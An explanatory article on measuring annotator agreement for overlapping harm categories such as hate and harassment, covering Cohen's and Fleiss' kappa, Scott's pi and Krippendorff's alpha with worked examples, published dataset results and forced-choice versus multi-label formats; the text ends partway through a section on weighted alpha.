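# Measuring annotator agreement on AI safety labels when categories overlap

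## What annotator agreement measures, and how harm categories overlap

Training or testing a system that catches harmful content requires labelled examples, such as a prompt labelled as a request for help with self-harm, a post labelled as hate speech, or a reply labelled as harmless. The prompts, posts and replies are called items. The people or language models that label them are annotators, and the written definitions and instructions they follow are the labelling policy. Annotator agreement is the extent to which annotators working independently under the same policy give the same items the same labels. Projects measure it because it is about the easiest evidence to get that a label depends on the item rather than on who labelled it. The standard statistics, Cohen's kappa and its relatives, assume that every item belongs in exactly one category, but harm categories often overlap, so one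 item can belong in several.

Suppose someone comments under a school's post: "Mr Haddad lies, like everyone who prays the way he does. Nobody should speak to him." One annotator labels the comment hate and another labels it harassment. Do they disagree?

Both labels are right under the definitions that large companies publish. OpenAI, whose moderation service flags each category separately, defines harassment as harassing language towards "any target" and hate as content that promotes hate based on religion, race and several other characteristics. The comment targets Haddad and attacks him for his religion. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy forbids direct attacks on people over their religious affiliation, and its *Bullying and harassment* policy has a separate entry for claims about religious identity. Whether the annotators disagree therefore depends on what the labelling form allowed. If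 they had to pick exactly one category (a forced choice), they may have the same view of the comment and have picked different correct labels. If they could tick every category that applied, they do differ, because one left harassment blank and the other left hate blank, though this may only be because someone stopped reading the list too early.

### Three kinds of overlap

Two categories are both true of the Haddad comment, and such overlap is common. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine safety datasets and relabelled 32,460 conversations under 15 harm categories. Of the 16,423 unsafe conversations, 5,776 (35.17%) fell into two or more categories. A finer scheme would presumably give a higher share, because this one merged hate speech, discrimination and harassment into a single category and would count the Haddad comment only once. Platforms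 also find overlaps when they enforce their policies. In *Comment targeting people with Down syndrome* (2025), Meta describes a Facebook comment that called disabled people a different form of human and then mocked one of them by name. Meta concluded that the comment broke both its hateful conduct and harassment policies.

Under forced choice, this kind of overlap lowers agreement even when annotators make no mistakes. If two flawless annotators labeled the unsafe conversations in that benchmark and picked at random whenever several categories were true, they would match on every single-category item and on at most half of the rest. Their labels would therefore match on at most about 82% of items, with all of the disagreement caused by the form. Real annotators don't choose at random. A rule such as "choose the most severe category" would recover much of the lost agreement, while opposite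 habits, such as one annotator always choosing hate and the other harassment when both apply, would lower agreement further.

Sometimes one category sits inside another. OpenAI's list contains hate and also hate/threatening, which is hateful content that includes violence or serious harm towards the group, so anything in the second category also belongs to the first by definition. If one annotator chooses hate and another chooses hate/threatening, they agree that the item is hateful and differ at most over whether it contains a threat. A plain match-or-mismatch count treats this the same as a disagreement between hate and fraud, unless the project gives different pairs of categories different weights. The agreement figure therefore depends heavily on the level of reporting, since merging the two categories removes the mismatch. If each category has a separate yes/no flag, an annotator who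 ticks only hate/threatening, on the reasonable view that it implies hate, will appear to deny that the item is hate. The policy therefore has to say whether to tick both.

A different problem arises when the policy means two categories to exclude each other but doesn't settle where the border between them lies. For HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, three crowdworkers per post chose between hate speech, offensive and normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines the 950 test posts on which the three did not all agree. In 405 of them (42.6%), the split was only between hate speech and offensive. These annotators agreed that the post was bad but not on how bad it was. Letting them choose both labels would not help much, since "offensive" in that scheme is supposed to mean what falls short of hate speech. An unclear border lowers agreement on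 the two neighbouring categories but can leave it high elsewhere, and the size of the drop depends on how many borderline posts the project happened to collect.

It can be hard to tell which kind of overlap is present. In *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) built a set of 24,051 Arabic prompts in seven harm categories and reported Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, for each category. Kappa was 0.89 for adult content, 0.84 for hate speech and 0.72 for harassment. They attribute the lower figures to overlap between harassment, bullying and harming others, and give the example of a prompt about pushing a colleague on the stairs, which annotators split between bullying and harming others. The prompt could belong to both categories, or the boundary between them could be unclear. Overlap is a plausible explanation for the lower figures, but they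 did not test it against others. Their annotators also wrote the prompts themselves, with particular harms in mind, which probably made agreement higher in every category than it would be for prompts from real users.

### Raw agreement and the correction for chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It's easy to understand but hard to compare across label sets. Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two annotators who label at random will match on half of all items if there are two equally likely categories, and on a third if there are three. Raw agreement also rises when nearly all items fall into one category, as they do when a harm is rare.

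An agreement coefficient corrects for this. Write Ao for the observed agreement and Ae for the agreement that a stated model of chance predicts. Then 1 − Ae is the room for improvement over chance, Ao − Ae is the improvement that the annotators achieved, and the coefficient is the ratio:

(Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

The coefficient equals 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and less than 0 for agreement below chance. Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa all have this form, but they calculate Ae, the agreement expected by chance, differently.

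Take two annotators who label 100 items safe or unsafe:

| | B: unsafe | B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsafe | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: safe | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Raw agreement is (20 + 60) / 100 = 0.80. Each annotator labels 30% of items unsafe. If their labels had nothing to do with the items, both would choose unsafe on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of items and safe on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so chance agreement is 0.58. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, which means the annotators reached about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Zaghouani and colleagues found a similar gap when they used GPT-5.2 to judge whether model responses were safe. It matched a human annotator on 77.7% of 242 responses, but kappa was 0.44.

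Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own category rates. Scott's pi pools the two annotators' labels and uses the common rate for both. In the table above the rates are identical, so pi is also 0.52. If the 80 matching items stay the same but A says unsafe and B says safe on all 20 splits, A's rate of unsafe labels becomes 40% and B's becomes 20%. Raw agreement is still 0.80. For kappa, chance agreement falls to 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the coefficient rises to 0.545. For pi, the pooled rate is still 30% and chance agreement is still 0.58, so the coefficient stays at 0.52.

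Kappa can rise when one annotator becomes plainly stricter than the other. Artstein and Poesio think this is less paradoxical than it sounds, because kappa's chance model concerns the particular annotators who produced the data, while pi's concerns arbitrary annotators drawn from the same pool. Pi seems the better fit for a harm-labelling project that will keep hiring people, because a gap in strictness between A and B is part of the unreliability that users of the labels will inherit.

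Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to more than two annotators and requires the same number of labels on every item. Each item's score is the share of annotator pairs that agree. If two of three annotators label an item unsafe and one labels it safe, one of the three pairs agrees and the item scores 0.33. Ao is the average score over all items, and Ae is calculated from label rates pooled across annotators. Because it pools these rates, Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, despite its name. The "kappa" reported in papers with three or more annotators is often Fleiss' kappa.

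Krippendorff's alpha drops that requirement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Observed disagreement, Do, is the average distance between two labels for the same item. With plain categories, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't, so Do is 0.20 in the table. Expected disagreement, De, is the average distance between two labels drawn at random from all the labels, regardless of item. The table holds 200 labels, 60 unsafe and 140 safe, so the chance that two labels drawn without replacement differ is 2 × 60 × 140 / (200 × 199) = 0.422. Alpha is 1 − 0.20 / 0.422 = 0.526, or 0.53. Alpha differs slightly from pi because it never pairs a label with itself, and this correction shrinks as the number of labels grows.

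The main practical reason to prefer alpha is that it can handle missing labels, since few large projects get every annotator to label every item. Krippendorff pairs every label with every other label on the same item and weights the pairs so that each label counts once. An item with only one label has no pairs and is excluded. In his worked example, four observers give 41 of 48 possible labels, 40 of which can be paired, and alpha for unordered categories is 0.743.

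| Coefficient | Rates behind the chance figure | Annotators | Labels each item needs | Splits 10 and 10 | Splits 20 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | each annotator's own | two | both | 0.524 | 0.545 |
| Scott's pi | pooled | two | both | 0.524 | 0.524 |
| Fleiss' kappa | pooled | two or more | the same number throughout | 0.524 | 0.524 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | pooled | two or more | at least two | 0.526 | 0.526 |

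As the last column shows, alpha is closely related to pi. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), an otherwise useful guide to these measures, mistakenly equates alpha with Cohen's kappa for two annotators and complete data.

This arithmetic doesn't help with the Haddad comment. Moons and Vandervieren (2025) stress in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* that Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa require mutually exclusive categories, with one choice per annotator per item. If one annotator chooses hate and another chooses harassment, both kappas count a complete mismatch. Alpha with the 0-or-1 distance gives the same result, although its formula allows a smaller distance between the two categories.

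### Reliability and validity

All these coefficients measure reliability, meaning how consistently annotators apply a policy. They do not measure validity, which is whether the labels capture the harm the policy is meant to address. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity, not proof of it, since two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong. If a policy tells annotators to mark every item containing a slur as hate, two diligent people could reach a kappa close to 1 while both marking a post in which a victim quotes the abuse she received. Every figure in the worked table would stay the same if both annotators were wrong about all 20 items they both labeled unsafe.

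Low agreement indicates a problem but doesn't identify its cause. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) sorts the causes of disagreement over online toxicity into differences between the raters, problems with the text, unclear task descriptions and true randomness, so carelessness can explain only some of the disagreement.

HateXplain offers a partial check, because its crowdworkers also highlighted the words that justified their label. Muhumuza and colleagues took the posts whose labels were split between hate speech and offensive, and compared the highlights of annotators who had chosen different labels. In 58.2% of these pairs, at least half of the words marked by either annotator were marked by both, and some pairs marked exactly the same words. Annotators who had chosen the same label overlapped no more than this. Annotators who weren't reading the posts would be unlikely to overlap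 this much. But the overlap doesn't rule out every kind of noise, because someone could mark the slur and then click the wrong label. Muhumuza and colleagues also concede that, with three annotators per post, they can't separate a settled difference in standards from a one-off misjudgement.

An audit of safety data by language, *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), goes further and treats low agreement as "evidence about taxonomies, not about annotators". The lowest agreement it found was a kappa of 0.13, for Swahili labels from a project that had recruited local fact-checkers and documented its data with unusual care. That makes careless labeling a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the categories are at fault, since careful fact-checkers may still differ about what is harmful.

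More direct evidence comes from *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of Reddit threads in which three annotators recorded what type of claim a toxic comment implies about its target, such as bad behaviour, a bad trait or harm. For the English comments, Fleiss' kappa on that question was 0.06, barely above chance. The annotators then reviewed 47 of these comments to work out why they had differed. On the type of claim, all three had given the same answer for 38% of the comments. They attributed another 11% to mistakes. In 23% the answers differed but were all correct, and in 15% the annotators had read the comment differently and accepted each other's readings as legitimate. The remaining 13% involved conflicts they could not explain in any of these ways. The annotators were judging their own disagreements and could see everyone's answers, which may have made them more generous to each other. All three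 had also already agreed on the opening questions for those 47 comments, so the percentages exclude disagreements about whether a comment is toxic at all.

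## How well people have agreed on hate, harassment and offensive content

*ToxiREX* reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.06, near the bottom of the published range for online abuse, while a few datasets report figures above 0.9. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the annotators had to decide, which posts they saw and how much training they had, so anyone looking for a benchmark has to first check how each dataset defines its labels.

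### What current policies count as hate and as harassment

Neither of the large companies quoted earlier quite follows the usual shorthand that hate is an attack on a protected group and harassment is an attack on a person. Meta's policy on hateful conduct covers attacks on "a person or group of people" over race, ethnicity, national origin, religious affiliation, disability, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease, so an attack on one person is enough if it is about one of these traits. The Haddad comment counts as hateful conduct because Meta's list of banned insults includes allegations of dishonesty.

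OpenAI's harassment category covers "any target", so it can also apply to groups. In the company's own example, hateful content about chess players counts as harassment because playing chess isn't a protected trait. Taken literally, "any target" includes protected groups too, so most abuse of a religion would be flagged as both hate and harassment. A calm essay arguing that one ethnic group is inferior might be flagged only as hate, since it promotes hate without harassing anyone.

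Both labels therefore apply most clearly to abuse of an identifiable person over a protected trait. If the comment about Haddad had attacked only how he marked exams, it would be harassment at most. If it had attacked his religion without naming anyone, Meta would still class it as hateful conduct, and OpenAI would class it as hate and arguably as harassment too.

The boundaries between some categories depend on facts outside the text. Meta's harassment policy gives private individuals more protection than public figures, for whom Meta removes only severe attacks and certain attacks that tag them directly. An annotator who doesn't recognise the name of a regional politician may apply the wrong rule. Companies also categorise threats differently. OpenAI has a hate/threatening label, whereas Meta handles serious threats under a separate policy on violence and incitement.

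The definitions also change. An earlier version of Meta's policy listed "I despise" and "I can't stand" among the banned expressions of contempt, but the current version does not. Labels collected under the old wording therefore show how well annotators agreed on a different rule.

### Results from before 2025

The older figures are worth knowing because people still quote them and the same problems keep recurring, but a new project shouldn't use them as targets.

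For *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues collected 541 German tweets about the refugee crisis in early 2016. Two from a group of six researchers labelled each tweet as hate speech or not. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38, although all six knew the definitions in the literature. The team then recruited 56 members of the public to judge 20 tweets each. Participants answered yes or no on whether a tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated its offensiveness from 1 to 6. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the questions and groups. Showing 25 participants Twitter's definition above every tweet did not consistently raise alpha.

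Yet the two groups ranked the tweets in much the same way. The share of people calling a tweet hate speech in one group correlated at 0.895 with the share in the other. Low agreement between individuals and a stable average are compatible, and the Spearman–Brown formula from psychology predicts roughly this result. If single labels have reliability r, the average of k labels has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

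With r = 0.23 and k = 28, about the size of each group, the formula gives 0.89. Ross and colleagues therefore suggest collecting many labels per tweet and averaging them, but they warn that this doesn't make the original labels more reliable. Averaging also changes what the data measure. An average of 0.5 means that the public is split, and a moderator still has to decide whether the tweet breaks the rule.

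An alternative is to drop distinctions that annotators don't make consistently. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, tested many abuse labels over several rounds and merged those that were closely correlated. Crowdworkers then labeled 80,000 tweets as abusive, hateful, normal or spam, with five votes per tweet. The winning label got at least four votes on 55.9% of the tweets, three on about 36.6%, and two on the remaining 7.5%. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement.

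Merging categories can never lower raw agreement, because it only removes ways to differ. It can lower a chance-corrected coefficient, though. Take two invented pairs of annotators who each label 100 items as hate, harassment or neither, with the splits running equally in both directions:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say hate | 10 | 20 |
| Both say harassment | 10 | 20 |
| Both say neither | 50 | 40 |
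| Hate against harassment | 20 | 0 |
| Hate against neither | 5 | 10 |
| Harassment against neither | 5 | 10 |
| Scott's pi, three categories | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Scott's pi, hate and harassment merged | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Pair 1 can tell harm from no harm but confuses hate with harassment, so merging those two labels raises agreement a great deal. Pair 2 never confuses the two but is poor at telling harm from no harm, so merging removes the distinction they make well. Comparing the coefficient before and after a merge is therefore an easy way to find which distinction annotators disagree on. But a project that chooses a merge because the coefficient rose should check the new coefficient on fresh items, and should keep the original labels in case someone later needs the distinction.

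Two categories can often occur together and still mean different things, so correlation alone is a poor reason to merge them. In *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) studied what people say to chatbots. Eight gender studies students labelled 6,837 examples from three systems. At least three students labelled each example, and they could select several types of abuse at once. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.69 for whether an example was abusive at all. By type, it was 0.96 for racism, 0.84 for sexual harassment, 0.83 for homophobia, 0.73 for ableism and 0.63 for sexism. It was only 0.26 for whether the abuse was explicit or implicit.

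Of the examples labelled sexist, 47% were also labelled sexual harassment, but only about 22% of the sexual harassment examples were also labelled sexist. The percentages differ mostly because sexual harassment was more common, making up 39.65% of the abusive examples compared with 19.44% for sexism. The overlap itself was roughly 9% of the abusive examples. Only one of the two labels applied to the other four-fifths of the sexual and sexist examples, and a merged category would have hidden that distinction.

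The students disagreed about how sexual harassment relates to sexism. Some regarded all sexual harassment as sexist because it is rooted in misogyny, which would put one category wholly inside the other. Others reserved sexism for things like gendered slurs. This disagreement probably explains part of the gap between 0.63 and 0.84, and a sentence in the labelling policy could have settled it. The higher figures also need some caution, because the annotators were similar in age and training, and 92% of the abuse was aimed at the chatbot, which leaves little doubt about the target of a message like "I wanna see you naked".

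*A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues, 2025) covers 28 datasets with English text, all published between 2016 and 2023. Only 13 reported both an agreement figure and the name of the measure. Another five gave a figure without naming the measure. One had a single annotator, and the makers of another deleted every item on which their two annotators disagreed, leaving no disagreement to measure.

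The lowest figure that Bäumler and colleagues could identify was an alpha of 0.15, for English tweets that annotators could mark as any combination of abusive, hateful, offensive, disrespectful, fearful and normal. Two annotators are unlikely to separate abusive from offensive and disrespectful in the same way. Among the highest figures were a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93 for HateCheck and a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 for CONAN, neither of which consists of posts collected from a platform. For CONAN, charity staff were asked to write typical examples of hate speech, which people easily agree on. Alpha was 0.52 for a dataset whose writers were trying to fool a classifier.

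Agreement on datasets of real posts and comments was often in between. HateXplain had an alpha of 0.46, and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks had 0.45.

### The 2026 study of twelve Twitter samples

The largest recent record shows much the same result. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. They employed 36 annotators, three for each sample, and all three gave every tweet in the sample exactly one label of hate, offensive or neutral. Hate was defined by Twitter's policy at the time, and offensive meant abusive, profane or insulting language that did not target a protected group, so the categories excluded each other by definition.

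Fleiss' kappa was 0.50 overall. Two annotators then judged whether each tweet that a majority had called hate was violent, meaning that it explicitly called for physical harm or extermination, or made a direct threat. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.65 with all the samples pooled.

| Sample | Hate, offensive or neutral (Fleiss' kappa, three annotators) | Violent or non-violent hate (Cohen's kappa, two annotators) | Hateful tweets in the second task |
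|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.43 | 0.61 | 162 |
| English | 0.42 | 0.66 | 114 |
| French | 0.51 | 0.79 | 314 |
| German | 0.62 | 0.62 | 214 |
| Indonesian | 0.43 | 0.79 | 84 |
| Portuguese | 0.38 | 0.74 | 97 |
| Spanish | 0.36 | 0.45 | 199 |
| Turkish | 0.65 | 0.74 | 192 |
| India | 0.63 | 0.61 | 294 |
| Kenya | 0.51 | 0.49 | 117 |
| Nigeria | 0.53 | 0.48 | 107 |
| United States | 0.64 | 0.39 | 137 |

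Each sample had its own three annotators, so the higher agreement in Turkish than in Spanish may be due to the annotators rather than to hate being clearer in Turkish. A sample with high agreement on one question can also have low agreement on the other. The United States sample has the second-highest kappa in the first column and the lowest in the second, and the pattern is nearly the reverse for the Portuguese sample.

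The violence figures also come from far fewer tweets, about 2,000. The second task covered only tweets that a majority had already labeled hateful, so it left out most borderline cases. We therefore can't conclude from a kappa of 0.65 that people would identify violent hate as reliably in an ordinary feed.

The three-way kappa of 0.50 also barely measures agreement on hate. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Suppose annotators mark 0.3% of tweets hateful, 4% offensive (an assumed figure) and the rest neutral. Then about 93% of the disagreement expected by chance is between offensive and neutral. Annotators who agreed perfectly on everything else but assigned their hate labels at random would still score about 0.93. A project studying hate needs a separate agreement figure for hate against everything else, however high the three-way kappa is.

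### Training annotators until they agree

The 2026 labels extend a dataset that the same group described earlier. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had each annotator practise on 100 posts from existing hate speech datasets, and repeated the exercise until Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.7. That is slightly above 0.66, which Ross and colleagues give as Krippendorff's minimum for work that can tolerate some uncertainty. The annotators had to follow extensive written guidelines and set aside their own views, which researchers call a prescriptive approach. A descriptive approach asks annotators what they personally think.

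Agreement of 0.7 is decent evidence that the policy can be taught. Three people learned to apply the same rules in much the same way, so perhaps a fourth could too. Ross and colleagues, who printed a definition above each tweet, could not show this for their definition. Teachability matters to a platform that wants to treat similar posts similarly.

However, a hundred posts is a small sample, so a group whose true agreement is slightly below 0.7 will sometimes pass by luck. If its chance of passing is one in five each time, it has nearly an even chance of passing within three attempts. The passing score therefore tends to overstate the group's agreement, and a project should instead report the agreement measured in the main labelling.

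For the main labelling, *HateDay* gives only raw agreement. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, two of three agreed on 6.4%, and all three differed on 0.2%. On average, two annotators therefore agreed about 95.5% of the time. The larger 2026 version has a kappa of only 0.50, which is compatible with this raw agreement if chance agreement was about 0.91. Chance agreement could easily be that high when nearly every tweet is neutral.

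Alpha was at least 0.7 on the practice posts, and kappa was 0.50 on the real tweets. The annotators may have drifted from the guidelines over thousands of posts, but the difference between the two sets of posts could also explain the lower figure. The practice posts came from collections that researchers had built to study hate speech, while the real ones were a random sample of tweets with very little hate. A fairer test would have included practice posts from the same random sample, with extra hateful posts added and reported separately.

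Once annotators have been trained to set their own reactions aside, their agreement doesn't show how many ordinary readers would call a post hateful. The untrained participants in Ross and colleagues' survey, whose alphas were below 0.3, are a better guide to that, even though there were only 56 of them. High agreement among trained annotators and low agreement among untrained ones can both be accurate for the same policy, and together they would suggest that moderators can enforce it consistently but that many users will find the decisions surprising.

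One person can also have a large influence on the final labels. In the 2026 study, the first author reviewed every tweet that any annotator had called hateful and corrected the label where necessary. This probably made the labels more consistent across twelve samples. However, the kappa of 0.50 measures agreement before this review, and there is no agreement figure for the reviewer's corrections.

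*ConvAbuse* took a looser approach and did not force its annotators to agree. They went through three practice rounds of 100 examples and discussed the categories with low agreement. Cercas Curry and colleagues then discarded the practice data and calculated alpha on the rest. The published table includes the alpha of 0.26 for explicit against implicit abuse. With a strict threshold, the team might have dropped that question or kept training the annotators until they shared a convention.

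### Whether hate and offence are the same question

In the 2026 study, "offensive" means rude language that does not target protected groups, although in ordinary speech offence is something a reader feels. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue in *Subjective Isms?* that conflating hate and offence can invalidate findings about hate speech.

They criticize the growing practice of treating every annotator's reading as valid. They accept it for tasks like sentiment analysis, where people judge the feeling a text expresses, but not for sexism and racism, which rest on stereotypes that a society shares. Researchers can list a society's beliefs about women without asking whether a particular annotator shares them or minds hearing them. Whether a sentence draws on such a stereotype therefore has a correct answer for a given time and culture, although how offensive the sentence is depends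 on the reader.

On this view, an annotator who sees nothing sexist in the claim that women need to be protected hasn't given a second valid reading. The annotator may have missed the stereotype because it sounds kind, may lack the experience to recognise it, or may agree with it and not want to call it sexist. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat recommend asking about hate and offence separately, recruiting people with relevant experience, and letting annotators say when they lack the experience to judge an item.

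The survey by Ross and colleagues provides some support for separate questions, although it asked about banning as well as offence. Participants who saw no definition called 40.3% of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban only 17.6%. Among those who saw Twitter's definition, both figures were 32.6%, and the two answers differed in 3.6% of cases. People can evidently think that a tweet is hateful but should stay up, though the wording of a form can remove that distinction from their answers.

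*ConvAbuse*, which shares two of its three authors with the later paper, argues for keeping disagreement because individuals and cultures perceive hate differently, and reducing their labels to one "correct" answer can erase minority perspectives. Cercas Curry and colleagues therefore kept every annotator's label and tested their classifiers against all of them. For example, if only one of three annotators recognises a coded insult, because people have used it against her, a majority vote would discard the only informed label.

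*Subjective Isms?* makes nearly the same point about minorities with lived experience, so both sides have reason to store individual labels. They disagree about whether a dissenting label is one of several legitimate readings or evidence about which reading is right.

Whether shared norms can settle a label depends largely on whether the culture has a clear norm. It usually does for an established slur, but when half a country regards a stereotype as common sense, appealing to shared norms just moves the dispute from the annotators to whoever states the norm. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat concede that norms are unclear in borderline cases, that researchers often work on such cases, and that it may be impossible to recruit people who can recognise every instance. Eight students of gender studies reached an alpha of 0.63 for sexism, which suggests that expertise alone won't resolve the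 borderline cases either.

The advice to ask about hate and offensiveness separately is sound even if the philosophical argument for it is wrong. With separate questions, annotators can mark a polite sentence as hateful but inoffensive, or a string of swearing as offensive but harmless to any protected group. If they have to choose one label from hate, offensive and neutral, they can't record both answers, and low agreement could come from disagreement on either question.

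### Why figures from different formats don't form a ranking

The main results can go in one table, which makes it tempting to sort them by the last column.

| Source | Year | Annotators per item | What each annotator decided | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, researchers | 2017 | 2 of 6 | hate speech, yes or no | alpha | 0.38 |
| Ross and colleagues, public | 2017 | 25 or 31 | hate and ban, yes or no; offensiveness, 1 to 6 | alpha | 0.18 to 0.29 |
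| Founta and colleagues | 2018 | 5 | one of four labels | items with at least four matching votes | 55.9% |
| HateXplain, in Bäumler and colleagues | 2021 | 3 | one of three labels | alpha | 0.46 |
| *ConvAbuse*, any abuse | 2021 | at least 3 of 8 | abusive or not | alpha | 0.69 |
| *ConvAbuse*, sexual harassment | 2021 | at least 3 of 8 | one of eight types, several allowed | alpha | 0.84 |
| *HateDay* | 2024 | 3 | one of three labels | items on which all three matched | 93.4% |
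| Tonneau and colleagues, main labels | 2026 | 3 | one of three labels | Fleiss' kappa | 0.50 |
| Tonneau and colleagues, violence | 2026 | 2 | violent or not, hateful tweets only | Cohen's kappa | 0.65 |

The figures in these rows measure different things. The 0.84 is for one category that annotators could tick alongside others, so someone who thought an example was both sexist and sexual harassment could tick both. The 0.50 comes from a form that allowed only one of three choices, and it combines three distinctions into one number.

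Agreement depends on the question asked, even when the annotators and posts are the same. In a 2018 dataset of tweets about women that Bäumler and colleagues list, agreement was 0.81 on whether a tweet was misogynous and 0.45 on what kind of misogyny it was. The choice of coefficient can make an even larger difference. For calls for violence in the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of posts from the social network Gab, Fleiss' kappa was 0.28 and a prevalence-adjusted kappa was 0.97. The adjusted version fixes chance agreement at one half for a yes/no question, so 0.97 is a raw agreement of 98.5% on another scale. Bäumler and colleagues warn against using differences in agreement as the only sign of quality, because the figures depend heavily on the samples, annotators, labels, guidelines and political setting.

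The survey also includes two related Twitter datasets from 2016, only one of which let annotators label a tweet as both racist and sexist. Kappa was 0.84 for the dataset with the choices racism, sexism and neither, and 0.57 for the one that added "both". This comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra choice, because researchers labelled the first dataset themselves, while crowdworkers and activists labelled the second, and the datasets differed in size. A direct test would have the same people label the same tweets with and without that option.

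## When each annotator must choose one category: weighted kappa and alpha

Most of the datasets compared so far allowed only one label per item. The other labels that annotators would have added can't be recovered from such data, but weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can still treat confusing hate with harassment as less serious than confusing hate with harmless text. Someone has to decide how much less serious it is, and the result depends on that choice.

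### What a forced choice leaves out

When two labels fit a comment equally well and two annotators each pick one at random, they match only half the time. If every comment in a dataset were like the one about Haddad, their kappa would be about 0, the same as if they had labelled without reading, even though they interpret every comment the same way.

Forced choice can also make annotators appear to agree when they don't. An annotator who thinks the comment is only hate will match one who thinks it fits both categories and happens to pick hate.

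A written rule for ties removes the randomness but discards information about overlap. Artstein and Poesio describe an example from research on dialogue, where annotators label what each utterance does. An answer to a question can state a fact and also acknowledge the question. When one team let annotators mark each function separately, Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.76 for answers down to 0.15 for utterances that commit the speaker to something. Many researchers went back to one label per utterance, and a widely used list of 42 labels reached 0.80. The two studies used different conversations, so the format may not explain the whole difference. But single labels can't show that an utterance did two things. Similarly, a rule such as "if both apply, choose hate" would make harm labels more consistent but would make harassment look rarer than it is.

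Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine how this affects tests of judge models, language models that stand in for human annotators. They call it rating indeterminacy when an annotator could reasonably give an item more than one rating. They compare forced choice with asking for a response set, which is every rating the annotator finds reasonable.

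For a yes/no question, such as whether a reply is toxic, the possible response sets are yes alone, no alone, and both. Let y be the share of annotators who would accept only yes, b the share who would accept both, and f the chance that someone who accepts both picks yes when forced to choose. The share who pick yes is then

y + f × b

If f is one half and half of the annotators pick yes, all of them may find both answers reasonable, or half may be sure of yes and half sure of no. The forced choices look the same in both cases, even though the annotators agree completely in the first and are divided in the second. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), states the general result that infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same forced choices, unless the form has an option for every possible set.

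Forcing annotators to choose one category can change which replies a platform filters. Suppose 40% of annotators pick "toxic" for a reply, and the platform filters any reply that at least half of people would accept as toxic. Based on the forced choices, the platform would leave the reply up. But if 30% of those who picked "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", the share who accept it is 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 58%, so the platform should filter the reply.

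Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. For each of several agreement measures, they picked the judge model that agreed best with people, then checked how well it filtered content and estimated how common a property was. Judge models chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. The models resolved ties between acceptable answers in very different ways. On a task about whether summaries were fluent, the estimated rate at which a model that picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. A judge model can therefore match people's forced choices while differing from them about which answers are acceptable, or the reverse.

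However, the researchers did not collect response sets. They calculated them from people's forced choices under a range of assumptions, so the 31% estimates how badly the usual method can go wrong, not its typical error. They also assumed that everyone who accepts the same answers on an item is equally likely to pick each of them. This is doubtful for harm labels, since one annotator may always favour hate and another harassment.

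Their practical advice doesn't depend much on the 31%. They recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" to yes/no questions, or asking for response sets where that isn't possible. A project that already has forced-choice data can have annotators rate a small sample in both formats to estimate how they resolve ties. In the experiments, a sample of 100 ratings collected both ways worked almost as well as knowing the tie-breaking habits exactly. Rating a hundred items takes a few hours, so this seems worth doing before relabeling a whole dataset.

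### How weighted kappa and alpha are calculated

If each annotator's single choice is the only data available, the remaining option is to weight disagreements by how serious they are. Artstein and Poesio call treating all disagreements equally a serious limitation of ordinary kappa and pi. In dialogue annotation, for example, mistaking an acceptance for a rejection is clearly worse than confusing two kinds of question. They regard alpha as "indispensable" when some categories are closer to each other than others.

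The calculation starts from a distance table, which gives a number from 0 to 1 for each pair of categories. In this one, confusing hate with harassment counts half as much as confusing either with none:

| | Hate | Harassment | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Harassment | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |

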